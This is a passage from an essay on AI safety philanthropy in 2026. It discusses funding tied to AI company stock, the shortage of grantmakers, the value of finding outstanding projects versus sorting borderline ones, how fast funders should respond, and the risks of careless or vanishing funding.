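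Much of this wealth was in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI that employees could not easily sell. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of money depended on the two companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

The founders propose making it less risky to start an organisation. Someone with a safe job may not leave it for months of uncertain fundraising, but might leave for a quick first grant of $25,000. Organisations also take time to grow, so if funders want some that can use $5 million well in 2028, somebody has to make small grants now.

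There was little sign of a surplus for small projects in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in July that he would happily have seen his choices in the SFF round receive vastly more money than the round had. The Transformative AI Fund itself was short of money. The forecast could still be right, because it concerns the next few years.

A shortage of grantmakers may explain why small grants can be hard to get in a field that has billions of dollars. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving alone expected to direct about $1 billion to AI projects in 2026. If 60 people gave out that much in grants of the LTFF's average size, each would have to make about 390 a year, more than one a day. Large funders therefore make large grants, and a researcher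 who wants $30,000 can still struggle to get it.

Both pieces encourage people to become grantmakers, so their writers had a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient Giving has acted on it by closing an open call for applications. Its staff wanted more time to work out which organisations were missing and to recruit people to start them, even though this takes far more staff time per dollar.

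### The case for searching instead of sorting

That decision reflects a different view of a grantmaker's job. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, argues that most of the value comes from finding or creating projects far above the funding bar, and that choosing between projects near the bar matters much less.

In the essay's example, a dollar spent on a project at the funding bar does one unit of good. A grantmaker who finds a new project that does ten units per dollar, and moves $1 million to it from a project at the bar, gains nine million units. That is 18 times the half million units gained by correctly approving a $1 million project that does 1.5 units per dollar, or by correctly rejecting one that does 0.5.

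The comparison leaves out time. If settling a borderline case takes two hours, searching is the better use of time only if finding an outstanding project takes less than 36 hours on average, including searches that find nothing. The comparison also assumes that nobody else would have funded the outstanding project. That is plausible for an organisation the grantmaker helped to create, but less so for a brilliant applicant whom other funders are also considering.

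A Coefficient Giving grantmaker reached a similar conclusion in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, published in November 2025. Parikh also doubts that more hours of evaluation are what the field most needs to spend billions well. He would rather people got better at noticing important ideas that others have overlooked.

Chen has tried creating projects directly by starting Surplus, an incubator for AI safety and effective altruism software. He discussed it with Habryka in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

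The Transformative AI Fund's founders would agree that a few big successes matter most, but they want to find them through open applications. They expect many of their best grants to be for projects that nobody would have thought to ask for. Stein-Perlman, however, thinks most great ideas come through a grantmaker's network. A funder who relies on a network can move quickly because they already know the people in it, but they will miss good applicants whom nobody in the network knows.

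### How fast a funder should be

When money is scarce, a carelessly approved grant takes money from a better project, so a funder has good reason to collect applications and compare them, as Lightspeed did, even if some people have to wait. A bad grant displaces less when organisations are scarce, and a slow answer may lose a founder, so there is more reason to decide on small first grants quickly and separately. Even then, a bad grant uses money that a donor could have saved for a better project the next year.

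If outstanding projects matter most, the average response time matters little, but delaying the best applicants loses a lot of value. Suppose a two-month wait causes one in ten founders of projects like Stein-Perlman's best one to take another job. The expected loss on each $1 million project is then 900,000 units, almost twice the gain from getting a borderline decision right. A funder who believed this would look through new applications every day, answer the best few immediately, and let the borderline ones wait for a round. But the best ones are hard to recognise at a glance, and a funder who can't do so will mostly speed up grants to well-known people.

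Funding harmful projects quickly is still unsafe, despite these arguments. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (November 2026) worried that the field might be returning to the freewheeling grants of 2022, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make them go better this time. He wanted someone to set up a way of reporting problems across the field, but wasn't sure how to do it without discouraging people from speaking or acting. Chen suggested a kind of court for such disputes. Someone who approves grants alone in an afternoon could then at least find out whether others had made serious complaints about an applicant.

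The new money could also disappear, as it did in 2022. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Another respondent thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. It would still hurt someone who had left a safe job for a quick $25,000 grant and was counting on a larger one to follow.
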